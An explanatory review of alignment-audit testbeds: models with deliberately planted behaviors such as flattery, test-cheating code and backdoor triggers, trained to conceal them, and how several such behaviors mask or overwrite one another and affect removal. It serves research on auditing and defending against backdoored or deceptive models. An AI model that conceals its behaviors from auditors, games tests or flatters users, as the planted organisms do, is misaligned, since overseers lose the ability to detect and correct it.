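# Testing alignment audits on models with several interacting planted behaviors

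## What is a planted-behavior testbed, and why put several behaviors in one model?

A planted-behavior testbed is a set of language models that researchers have deliberately trained to have unwanted behaviors, together with a rule for scoring attempts to find those behaviors. In these attempts, called alignment audits, people or AI agents investigate a model for hidden or unintended behaviors. A model with a planted behavior is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for animals that are harder to study. Many papers call the planted behavior a quirk.

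The approach is only a few years old. In August 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, wrote in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that researchers had almost no strong evidence about the failures they feared most, such as AI systems that deceive their operators or their own training process. They proposed producing such failures on purpose to study them. Planted behaviors are now also used to test auditing methods. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes AI agents that Anthropic tested on models with planted problems and then used on a real model, Claude 4. A method's results on a testbed can therefore affect whether people trust it to audit models that the public uses.

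### A model that flatters

One of the organisms released in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a flatterer. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, which flatters the user in every conversation, though always in a sensible and appropriate way. Then they trained it not to admit this. It will probably praise a mediocre poem warmly, then fail to mention the flattery when the user asks about its hidden tendencies.

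Suppose an auditor spends an hour with a model and reports that it flatters people. If the model is an ordinary commercial one, nobody can grade that report. Even if it is correct, the auditor may have missed something much worse. A report of "nothing found" is harder still to judge, because it could mean either that the model is clean or that the auditor is weak. With the organism, the people who trained it know the answer. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives this reason for starting from a known objective, which provides clear criteria for judging the audit once it is over. This matters more when AI agents carry out many audits. Anthropic makes a related argument about agents it built to repair alignment failures, whose repairs can be tested against an objective benchmark instead of relying on a fallible human judge.

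The answer key is incomplete, though, because it lists only the behaviors the researchers planted. Llama already had other behaviors, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove. They acknowledge that an auditor may therefore find a real fault that is missing from the key.

### How researchers plant a behavior

Researchers almost always plant behaviors by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The methods differ in what those texts contain.

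In transcript distillation, researchers instruct a different AI model to act as PRISM-4 with a given habit, have it hold thousands of short conversations, and fine-tune the target model on its replies. *AuditBench* used 3,000 such conversations for each behavior, including some borderline cases in which the habit should not appear. It also used 3,000 ordinary conversations to keep the model's behavior normal on most inputs.

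Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the target model on descriptions of a behavior, with no demonstrations of it. An AI model writes a fictional backstory in which researchers discover the behavior in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts. A second model expands these into 40,000 documents describing evaluations of PRISM-4 that never took place. After training on the documents, the target model shows the behavior when a prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

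Backdoor data trains a model to give an unwanted response when a prompt contains a trigger, and a normal response to similar prompts without it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes all its quirks as a trigger plus a reaction, but its triggers can be as broad as a topic. For example, one of its models mentions submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. A backdoor in the narrower sense needs something specific in the input, such as a particular phrase.

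*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses two rates to check that a trigger controls the behavior. The first, r, is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the behavior, and the second, r_c, is the same share on counterfactual prompts with the trigger removed. A sound backdoor has a high r and a low r_c. If both are high, the model has learned to misbehave with or without the trigger, so an auditor who finds the behavior has not found a backdoor.

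Researchers rarely retrain the whole network for any of this. They use low-rank adapters, usually known by the abbreviation LoRA. Let W be one of the model's weight matrices. The method freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, so that the altered model computes with

W′ = W + BA.

The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million numbers, an adapter of rank 64 (the rank in *AuditBench*) has only about one million. Adapters are cheap to train and to store, and one can add them together:

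W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

A simple way to try to put two behaviors into one model is to train an adapter for each and add both adapters to the model's weights. The combined model is not guaranteed to show both behaviors as they appear separately, because the network's many layers are nonlinear.

Sheshadri and colleagues already add adapters in this way, because their organisms need a second round of training. After planting, the models often confess their behavior when asked, which makes the audit uninteresting and the models poor stand-ins for one that hides something. The researchers therefore add concealment training. An automated interrogator tries to extract confessions, and another AI model rewrites each confession so that it reveals nothing. The organism then trains on the rewritten versions. A stricter variant also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. This stage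 trains a second adapter while the first stays frozen, and the researchers add the two. The training data also includes demonstrations of the planted behavior, so that the model keeps the behavior while learning to conceal it.

Strictly speaking, then, even a "single-behavior" organism has two trained behaviors, the flattery and the silence about it. The two interact by design, because the silence is there to make the flattery harder to find.

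### How an audit proceeds

The simplest audit is a conversation in which the auditor asks for feedback on good and bad work, varies the user's persona and the instructions, and looks for patterns. Black-box tools need only the model's inputs and outputs. One of them, prefilling, starts the model's reply with words the auditor chose, such as "The habit I was told not to mention is", and lets the model continue. Another makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Concealment training works mainly on the assistant's replies, so these user messages may reveal a behavior that the replies would hide. A third has the model continue raw text outside the chat format.

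White-box tools read or change what happens inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the model's internal activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, and an auditor can look for suspicious ones. A steering vector is a direction that the auditor adds to the activations to push the model toward, for example, being more candid. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it had to answer at that point. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language. If the auditor also has a copy of the model from before the behaviors were planted, they can run both models on the same input and examine the difference in activations.

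In *AuditBench* the auditor is itself an AI agent. It works until it has written 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then submits ten guesses about the planted behavior. The audit succeeds if a separate model judges that any of the ten is correct, so wrong guesses don't count against it. The detection rate is the share of successes in sixteen such audits for each combination of organism and tools. This scoring rule is tolerable for an organism with one planted behavior, but it would be a strange way to judge the audit of a model with an unknown number of problems.

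### Three designs that look alike

Each of the 56 models in *AuditBench* has just one of 14 planted behaviors, so the right answer to every audit is a single description. A suite of this kind compares tools across a variety of problems, but it does not test how auditors cope with many behaviors at once.

A different design puts several unrelated behaviors into the same model. Researchers might take three from the *AuditBench* list and train one model to flatter users, write code that cheats on its tests, and favor Russia's interests in policy discussions. A correct answer lists all three. Finding the flattery gives the auditor no information about the code, and nothing in the model shows when the list is complete.

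A model with one hidden objective can look much the same from the outside. Anthropic's example has 52 odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes where it does not belong, and they all come from a single aim. The model has learned that reward models, the automated graders in its training, wrongly favor these 52 things, and it does whatever it believes the graders will score highly. This aim also accounts for its secrecy, since Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that one of the supposed grader errors is a severe penalty for answers that admit to flaws in the training. The full answer to this audit includes both the cause and the habits that follow from it, and an auditor who works out the cause can use it to look for habits that have not yet appeared in any conversation.

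The difference affects how to interpret an auditor's score. An auditor who reports forty of the 52 habits may have found each one separately or inferred them all from a single discovery. That inference would not be possible if the forty behaviors were unrelated.

### Why plant several

The simplest argument for planting several behaviors in one model is that auditors outside the laboratory don't know how many problems a model has. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic first assessed a model family for alignment during its training, several issues came up, including the tendency the paper studies. An auditor who knows that a model has exactly one planted behavior can stop at the first convincing find. Stopping there on a real model could leave the worst problem untouched, and a testbed with one behavior per model can't penalize auditors for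 stopping early.

One problem may also change how another looks. Two behaviors from the *AuditBench* list can illustrate this in a thought experiment. A model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor can catch it by showing the model the same weak essay twice, once as an Anthropic researcher and once as somebody else, and comparing the replies. If the same model is also trained to flatter, it praises everyone, and the two replies look alike. The auditor would probably report the flattery correctly but miss the favoritism, which is still there and would show again if someone trained the flattery away.

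In a transcript that Anthropic published, an auditing agent ends its report with a list of further work that includes systematically testing how the behaviors combine or interfere.

*Three types of model organism* classes *AuditBench* as a worst-case suite, one that makes the problem as hard as possible in the hope that a method which succeeds there will also succeed on real models. Concealment training does make the organisms hard to audit. But if real models have several problems that obscure one another, an organism with a single isolated behavior is easier in that respect, so a method that succeeds on it may still fail on real models. A commenter on the same post cautions that an organism can show that a kind of failure exists but can never prove that one doesn't, which applies however many behaviors the organism has.

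### Why plant only one

The argument for planting only one behavior in each model is that failures are easier to attribute. When an audit of a one-behavior organism fails, the fault lies with the tool, the auditor, or a behavior that the model never learned. Researchers can rule out the last of these before the audit. To get a clean testbed, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened *AuditBench* organisms against two criteria fixed beforehand. An organism had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of an unmodified model, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

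When a model has a second planted behavior, there are many more possible explanations for an auditor's failure to find the first. The second behavior may mask the first, training the second may have weakened the first, or the auditor may have spent the whole budget investigating the second. Success is also harder to interpret, because a tool may have picked up traces of one behavior and led the auditor to the other by luck.

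Planting behaviors can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues warn that training a model solely to install a target behavior can cause "collateral damage" to its general abilities and to the naturalness of its output. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* raises the same concern about model organisms that become less coherent and less like anything a company would release. Each additional behavior is another chance to cause such damage, and an auditor who notices something wrong with the model may be noticing only the damage rather than a planted behavior.

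These objections seem right, and they are good reasons to build one-behavior models first, but weaker reasons to stop there. To learn whether flattery hides favoritism, researchers need a model with the flattery, a model with the favoritism, and a model with both, all made by the same recipe. The one-behavior models serve as controls. Researchers also need to measure how often each model expresses each behavior before they look at any audit results. The objections are right that testing combinations takes much more work. Fourteen behaviors make 91 pairs and 364 triples, too many to test them all, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

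### Entanglement

Suppose a person's stressful job makes them sleep badly and drink a lot of coffee. The coffee makes their sleep worse, and sleeping badly makes them drink more coffee. The coffee also keeps colleagues from noticing how tired they are. A doctor who treats only the sleep will misjudge the problem and probably fail to fix it. If the same person is also afraid of spiders, the doctor can treat that unrelated problem separately.

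The sleep and the coffee are entangled. Each depends on the other, so neither can be studied or changed alone. The post *engineering the generalisation landscape of llms*, which is about training such links into and out of models, uses "entanglement" to mean that the presence of one trait affects the probability of another. It helps auditors to distinguish the possible sources of the link. Two behaviors may have a common cause, as the chocolate and the other 51 habits do. Alternatively, one may influence the other directly, or both may draw on the same internal representation. For example, flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes could both depend on a model's internal estimate of what the user wants to hear, so an intervention that weakened the estimate would change both.

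Planting several behaviors in one model does not necessarily make them interact. A habit of flattery and a habit of cheating on code tests share the model's weights, but possibly nothing else. Researchers have to measure whether the behaviors stay independent.

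## In what ways can planted behaviors interact?

Planting a behavior B in a model that already has a behavior A can change how often the model shows A, how often auditors find A, or both. Let S be the set of behaviors that researchers have planted in a model. The expression rate E_A(S) is the share of suitable prompts on which the model shows A, and the detection rate D_A(S) is the share of audits that correctly identify A. For example, E_A({A}) is the expression rate when only A is planted, E_A({A, B}) is the rate when both are planted, and E_A(∅) is the rate before any planting.

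In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues measure whether a model shows a planted behavior separately from the audits. They generate 50 scenarios meant to elicit the behavior. An AI judge scores each response from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counts as showing the behavior. An auditor who never raises the right topic can miss a behavior that the model shows in nearly every scenario.

### Kinds of interaction

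Some of the vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted up to ten kinds of backdoor trigger in one classifier and found that triggers could coexist, overwrite one another or cross-activate.

Two planted behaviors coexist when neither changes how often the other occurs. For example, a model that flatters users and invents citations might do each as often as a model with only that behavior. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that several triggers can coexist in a language model without weakening one another.

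In overwriting, B weakens A's expression, so E_A({A, B}) is below E_A({A}). Suppose researchers train a model to promote itself and then to give curt answers. If the curt answers in the training data contain no self-promotion, the model may partly unlearn it.

Cross-activation means that one behavior's trigger elicits another behavior's reaction. Two of the quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* are a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. A model with both quirks would show cross-activation if it began to mention submarines when people asked about dinner. An ordinary expression test would miss this because researchers test the submarine habit on military prompts, so they also have to test it on food prompts.

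Masking lowers a behavior's detection without changing its expression, so D_A({A, B}) is below D_A({A}), while E_A is the same in both models. For example, suppose a model invents citations in long answers and occasionally insults the user. It invents as many citations as it would without the insults, but auditors spend their time on the insults. Geneticists use "masking" differently. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* explains that "epistasis" originally meant that one mutation masks the effect of another, which is closer to what this report calls overwriting. The term later came to cover any case in which a mutation's effect depends on other mutations.

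Amplification is an increase in either rate. A model trained to form emotional bonds with users may keep them talking longer, which gives it more chances to show a habit of deferring to them. Longer conversations seem to help auditors find deference. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified it in 17 of 64 audits with ordinary chat, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read summaries of another auditing agent's multi-turn conversations with the model.

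The last interaction is confusion, in which the auditor merges A and B into one wrong description. For example, if a model favors Russia's interests in policy discussions and also opposes AI regulation, an auditor who has seen a few examples of each might report that it distrusts Western governments, which is neither of the planted behaviors. Some protocols make this mistake more likely. In one test in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), the auditor reads a sample of a model's answers and either describes a single hidden quirk briefly or concludes that there is none. That is reasonable for models with one quirk, but with two it would push the auditor to combine them or leave one out.

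Auditors can also make the opposite error and report the pieces of one behavior without seeing what connects them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that makes models describe their own learned behaviors, and applied it to the replica of Anthropic's model with 52 odd habits and a single hidden aim. The model's descriptions covered 16 of the habits but never mentioned the aim, which was to score well with reward models.

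### Why expression comes first

Suppose auditors find A in 60% of audits when it is the only planted behavior and in 45% when B is there too. B may be hiding A, or training in B may have weakened A, leaving less to find. The drop in detection doesn't show masking unless someone has measured E_A in the combined model. An earlier measurement on the model with A alone isn't enough, because it predates the training that may have weakened A. Wang and colleagues make reliable expression of the behavior the first of their three requirements for any model organism.

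In code review, language models sometimes find a smaller share of planted flaws when a file contains more of them. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) planted one, three, five or nine security flaws in source files and asked language models to list them all. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94.4% of the flaws when each file had one and 46.4% when each had nine. Pushkar and colleagues conclude that the models in effect give up after finding a few. That may be right, but another language model wrote the flaws into the files, and if it sometimes wrote fewer than nine, the measured rate would fall even for a perfect reviewer. The Python results also fit the explanation badly, since Llama's rate rose from 51.1% with one flaw to 59.4% with nine.

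An unchanged E_A should be interpreted carefully. For example, when flattery hides favoritism toward Anthropic researchers, the researchers get as much praise as before, so E_A stays the same. This is still masking, but its cause is visible only in the rate of praise on prompts from other users.

### A two-by-two example

Isolating an interaction between two planted behaviors, such as flattery and writing code that cheats on its tests, takes at least four models.

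| Planted behaviors | Expression of A | Audits reporting A | Audits reporting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| A only | 80% | 60% | 5% |
| B only | 2% | 4% | 90% |
| A and B | 80% | 45% | 90% |

The effect of B on finding A is

D_A({A, B}) − D_A({A}) = 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15.

Expression of A stays at 80%, so this is masking. With only sixteen audits per model, as in *AuditBench*, a difference of fifteen percentage points would be two or three audits, which could easily be chance.

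The two models without A are there to catch lucky guesses. Any report of A in those models is a false alarm, and here the rate is 4% with or without B. Suppose instead that auditors who notice flattery tend to guess that the model games its tests as well, so that reports of A in the B-only model rise to 20%. Part of the 45% would then be guesswork. Subtracting the false alarms from both sides gives

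(0.45 − 0.20) − (0.60 − 0.04) = −0.31,

about twice the apparent effect.

Researchers may also want to know how often a single audit finds both behaviors. If neither behavior affected the search for the other, the expected rate would be the product of the two single-behavior rates, 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. Suppose the observed rate is 0.38. Most of the shortfall arises because the cheating is harder to find in the combined model. With that model's own rates, the expected rate under independence is 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405. The remaining gap is only 2.5 percentage points, but it means that auditors find the cheating in 42% of the audits that catch the flattery and in 70% of the few that miss it.

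Looking only at audits that found B first, to see how many went on to find A, can suggest that finding B makes A harder to find even when it doesn't. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) illustrates this with people searching a scene for two targets. In the example, people find target A 65% of the time when it is alone and target B 90% of the time, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. They therefore find both in 0.585 of trials. If B comes first in 80% of those, the share of all trials with B and then A is 0.468, while the share with B alone is 0.315. The rate of finding A after B is then 0.468 / (0.468 + 0.315), or just under 0.60, compared with 0.65 when A is alone. The rate is lower because the calculation discards every trial in which A came first, and those tend to be the trials in which A was easy to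 find.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the strong tool finds A in 60% of audits when A is alone and in 45% when B is present, while a weaker tool's rate falls from 20% to 15%. B lowers the strong tool's rate by more percentage points, but it lowers both rates by a quarter. *Learning epistatic polygenic phenotypes with Boolean interactions* makes the same point about genes, where a multiplicative effect becomes additive on a logarithmic scale. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they hoped for.

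### Where the interaction arises

The same drop from 60% to 45% can start in the training data, inside the network or in the auditor's attention.

If the transcripts used to teach flattery also include plenty of programming help with honest code, the model would learn to cheat less as well as to flatter, which would be overwriting. If the rate of cheating falls from 80% to 60%, and auditors still catch three quarters of it, detection falls from 60% to 45%. Training data can also cause masking, for example if the transcripts teach the model to describe its own work in glowing terms. The model would then cheat as often as before, but auditors who rely on its explanations would catch it less often.

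Cheating and flattery might both rely on the model's internal estimate of what will please whoever judges its work. The model still cheats on 80% of suitable prompts, but an auditor using a white-box tool might attribute strong signals related to pleasing the judge to flattery alone and not look for another cause. How often this happens would depend on how much the internal representations of cheating and flattery overlap.

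The auditor's attention can produce the drop in detection even if the two behaviors are unrelated. The best evidence comes from a study of people. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) hid semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests and asked 60 volunteers to find them. Some pictures had a faint face, some had a more obvious one, and some had both. The volunteers found the faint face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when the same picture also contained the obvious face. The faint face was identical in both versions, so nothing equivalent to a change in a behavior's expression could have caused the drop. In a smaller test with 18 radiologists, the rate fell from 68.5% to 50.0%.

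Their figures also show why the single-target condition matters. The volunteers found both faces in 46.7% of the two-face pictures, less than the 55.4% obtained by multiplying the detection rates from the single-face pictures. Multiplying the two rates from the two-face pictures gives 45.7%, so those pictures alone would have shown no sign of interference.

*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of this research, describes three explanations for why people miss a second target after finding the first. They may stop too early, they may look for more of what they have just found, or the first find may use up attention and working memory. The review finds some support for each explanation and concludes that none accounts for all the errors. Hollingworth and colleagues' results favor early stopping, since volunteers who had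 found the obvious face stopped looking for the faint one almost four seconds sooner than volunteers who had found nothing.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI auditors. The agent in *AuditBench* can't stop early because it has to use a fixed number of tokens, but it can use most of them on its first find. Sheshadri and colleagues report that even when there is only one behavior to find, agents underuse their tools, struggle to separate signal from noise and fail to turn evidence into hypotheses. A second behavior could plausibly make each of these problems worse.

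Researchers could test separately whether one behavior draws an auditor's attention away from another. They would mix conversations from a model that has only A with conversations from a model that has only B, and give the mixed set to an auditor. As a control, they would mix the same A conversations with conversations from a model with nothing planted. No model in this experiment has both behaviors, so if the auditor misses A more often in the set with B, neither training nor shared representations can be the reason.

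### Pairs, triples and larger sets

The 14 behaviors in *AuditBench* make 91 pairs. Each behavior is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sets, including the empty set. At sixteen audits per model, testing every pair with one tool takes 1,456 audits, and testing every set takes 262,144.

Pairs are enough if their effects predict those of larger sets. Biologists have a standard way to write this down for mutations, which *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) sets out. Applied to detection, it reads

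D_A(S) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ + Σ aᵢⱼₖ + …,

where the sums run over the single behaviors in S, then the pairs, then the triples, and so on. Each pair term is whatever the single effects leave unexplained, and each triple term is whatever the singles and pairs leave unexplained. If everything from the triples upward is close to zero, then 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 models are enough to predict the other 16,278.

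Software testers have long relied on something similar. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that roughly 40% of failures in one web server needed only a single input value to trigger them, another 30% needed a combination of two, and almost 90% needed three or fewer. Testing every pair would have missed about 30%. NIST (2016), the American standards institute, reports that nobody had found a failure that needed more than six factors.

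Testers also save effort by covering many pairs in each test. For 14 behaviors, seven models are enough. Each behavior goes into a different set of four of the first six models, chosen from fifteen possible sets, and the seventh model has nothing planted. Any two behaviors then occur together in at least one model, and each occurs without the other in at least one. But the first six models would carry about nine behaviors each. A software tester can conclude from a crash that some combination is faulty, but a lower detection rate in a model with nine behaviors could have dozens of causes. Average effects can also mislead. In *epistasis*, which many researchers regard as "the most diabolical form" of interaction, neither factor has any effect on average and only the combination matters.

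Pair tests fail when auditors can find the evidence for a behavior in more than one way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that auditors catch the cheating code either by reading it or by asking the model to explain it. Behavior B makes the code long and convoluted, and behavior C makes the model's explanations vague. With B alone, the explanations still reveal the cheating, and detection falls from 60% to 58%. With C alone, the code is still readable, and detection falls to 57%. Adding the two losses predicts 55% detection for a model with all three behaviors. But that model's code and explanations are both unclear, so detection might be 10%. The additional 45-point drop is a three-way effect that pair tests would not have predicted.

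Some apparent three-way effects come only from the scale used to measure detection. If three behaviors each cut detection by 25 points from a starting rate of 60%, adding the losses predicts a rate of −15%, which is impossible. The additive formula then needs a positive higher-order term to raise the prediction to at least zero, even if the behaviors affect the auditor separately.

Real data from other fields doesn't settle whether testing pairs is enough. *Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022) describes purely pairwise descriptions of nature as remarkably successful, but says this may be partly because researchers have studied larger interactions too little. In genetic and microbiome data, *Master regulators of evolution and the microbiome in higher dimensions* (2020) found that nearly significant effects in smaller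 groups often preceded significant effects in larger ones, so pair tests would have given some warning, though not for several of the larger effects. For planted behaviors, it probably makes sense to start with triples in which two behaviors could each block a different route to the evidence for the third.

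## Do several backdoors in one model stay independent?

Most experiments that plant several behaviors in one model use backdoors, because it is easy to check whether the trigger is in the prompt and whether the model gave the planted response. Apart from a few competitions in which teams hunt for hidden triggers, security researchers designed these experiments to study attacks and defenses, so they measure expression, which their papers call the attack success rate, rather than whether an auditor would find the backdoors. Backdoors planted together usually each worked about as often as they would alone, but removing one often removed others too.

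### Planting several at once

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* fine-tuned three language models of two to three billion parameters on tasks such as classifying movie reviews. It inserted each of the triggers "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" into 150 training examples and gave those examples the wrong label. Some copies of each model learned one trigger and others learned all three. In Llama 3.2 3B, "James Bond" produced the wrong label on 89.5% of test texts when it was the only trigger, and on 88.2% when the model had learned all three. Across the three models and three triggers, the largest difference between learning one trigger and learning all three was an increase of 1.5 percentage points.

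The researchers conclude that the triggers occupy separate regions inside the model. That goes further than the numbers do. All three triggers seem to lead to the same wrong answer, so the model had to learn three ways of setting off one behavior, and the triggers had little to compete over. Another experiment in the same paper also counts against full separation. The researchers trained Llama on "James Bond" together with other two-word names. Some of these were close to "James Bond" in the model's embedding space, where words that the model treats as similar lie near one another, and some were further away. They then tried incomplete or broken-up versions of the trigger, which gave these expression rates:

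| Text in the prompt | "James Bond" only | With similar names | With distant names |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| James | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| James, 20 other tokens, Bond | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

The three models behave almost identically when given the full trigger, so an ordinary expression test would find no interaction. Testing them with incomplete triggers reveals a large interaction. Extra poisoned examples can't explain it, since the model with distant names had them too. The model trained on similar triggers seems to have learned one broad trigger instead of several narrow ones.

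Backdoors appeared just as independent in the image classifiers that Li and colleagues trained when every trigger led to the same wrong label. In one standard network, ten triggers had an average expression rate of 97.96% when each had its own model and 97.95% when all ten shared a model. When the triggers instead had randomly chosen target labels, the average across four networks was 86.4%, compared with 98.5% for a shared target. Without one-trigger models for the random targets, it is unclear how much of this gap comes from interference and how much from a harder learning problem.

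The order of training mattered far more. When Li and colleagues planted the triggers one after another, the success rate of a single-pixel trigger fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after the second trigger was planted, and to 2.5% after the third. Ordinary forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the researchers say the training data still contained examples of the earlier triggers. Some triggers also set off the responses of others. The success rate of one of these triggers fell to 45%, then returned to 100% when the researchers planted a different trigger with a similar pixel pattern.

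Image generators offer a different test, because users often combine adapters that nobody trained together. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, made adapters with hidden triggers for the image generator Stable Diffusion. One kind normally draws an object such as a car, but draws a cat when the prompt mentions a "cool car". The other kind imitates an artistic style, but produces violent or disturbing pictures when the prompt includes "high-quality". When the researchers went from one adapter to four, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for the object backdoors and from 81.4% to 65.5% for the style backdoors. The larger drop for the style backdoors could come from general damage to the generator, because ordinary pictures also matched their prompts less well, especially with the style adapters.

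Some backdoors work less reliably when a model has several, even if researchers train them together. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a language model that they trained to use tools such as a calendar, a file system and a bank account. A typical backdoor makes the agent delete a file when it comes across the name of a particular city. Planted alone, the backdoors worked almost every time and almost never went off without the trigger. When the researchers trained two to four into one model together, 30 of 37 backdoors met a strict standard of activating at least 95% of the time with the trigger and under 5% without it.

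### Removing one of eight

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, carried out the most systematic study of removal. They worked with eight backdoors in four classes:

| Class | Responses |
|---|---|
| Language switching | Continue in French; continue in German |
| Sentiment steering | Describe something positive; describe something negative |
| Fixed sentence | Write "MY NAME IS BOB"; write "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
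| Letter case | Write only in capitals; write only in lowercase |

Each trigger is a sequence of three rare words. "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", for example, makes the model continue an English text in French. The researchers used six models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, with one to eight billion parameters. In the Qwen and Llama models they planted all eight backdoors at once, over 50 training steps in which each backdoor accounted for 1% of the texts. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors, which their developers had put into the original training data, so the researchers added only the other six. A few backdoors didn't work properly, mostly the letter-case ones in smaller models.

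To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web texts and inserted the trigger into 1% of them without changing anything else. The model learned to continue each text as if the trigger weren't there. Each removal took 20 steps of 1,024 texts, so only about 200 texts contained the trigger. Each removal started from the original model with all its backdoors, and the researchers then tested every trigger on 1,000 new texts.

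They also made a control model, which had the same further training on texts without any triggers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control's backdoors didn't fade, which suggests that learning other things isn't enough to remove them. The removals caused little general damage. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 before the removals and between 62.1 and 62.7 after each one.

Removing the German backdoor, or either of the letter-case backdoors, also suppressed the French one, and the effect was mostly mutual. A link between French and German makes sense, but it is less obvious why French would be linked to capital letters, and Bouger and colleagues don't identify a specific mechanism that the two share. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lowercase backdoor, and removing the lowercase backdoor weakened the language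 backdoors. The developers had planted the language backdoors during the original training and the researchers added the lowercase one much later, so backdoors don't have to be learned at the same time to be linked.

By contrast, the fixed-sentence backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", stayed at close to 100% when the researchers removed backdoors from any other class. Removing the fixed-sentence backdoors had some effect on the other classes, though removing Bob left French almost intact. Bob and Alice also affected each other unequally. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Removing it would then disturb parts that other backdoors use, while removing the others wouldn't disturb enough of the parts it uses.

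The model always chose the most likely next token in the tests, which may be a simpler explanation. A sentence that never varies is easy to learn, and its first word may be much more probable than any alternative. Removing the French backdoor could halve that margin without changing any output, so the expression rate would stay at 100%. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "MY" before and after each removal would show whether this happened.

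### How alike are two removals?

Bouger and colleagues suspected that a removal transfers when it changes the model in much the same way as the other backdoor's own removal would. They devised a measure of this, the Cross Activation Shift Distance. For the question of whether removing German also removes French, it works as follows:

1. Take English texts that end in the French trigger, and run them through the original model, which has all the backdoors, and through the model without the German one.
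2. At the last token, compare the activations of each component of the network (an attention head or a feed-forward block) in the two models. The researchers mainly use cosine distance, which measures how far an activation has turned and ignores its length.
3. Average this distance over the texts. The result is one number per component, and the full list of numbers is the shift profile of the German removal.
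4. Make the same kind of profile for the model from which the researchers removed the French backdoor itself. This is the reference.
5. Take the difference between the two profiles at each component, ignore the signs, and add up the differences.

If d_j(ℓ) is the average shift that removal j causes at component ℓ on texts with the trigger of backdoor b, then

CASD(j, b) = Σ_ℓ |d_j(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|.

Suppose a network has only three components. On texts with the French trigger, removing the French backdoor shifts the components by 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30. Removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.35, 0.12 and 0.25, and removing the Bob backdoor shifts them by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02. The distance from the French shifts is the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.12 for German and 0.35 + 0 + 0.28 = 0.63 for Bob. Removing the German backdoor should therefore suppress the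 French backdoor more than removing Bob would.

The real results follow this pattern. Bouger and colleagues calculated the distance throughout each removal run and compared it with how often the untargeted backdoor still worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended at a distance below 300, and those that left it working stayed well above 300. The French backdoor kept working at nearly full strength as the distance shrank, then collapsed once the distance fell below a certain point. Across all backdoors in this model, the rank correlation between distance and remaining expression was 0.93 according to the main text and 0.96 according to the appendix, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. It was also around 0.9 in the other Llama model and both Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

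These correlations look stronger than they are. Successive steps of one training run are not independent observations, because both quantities drift in one direction during the run. Replacing cosine distance with straight-line distance also lowers the correlation for the larger Qwen model from 0.90 to 0.73. The profiles record only the size of each shift, so two removals could push the same component equally far in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero.

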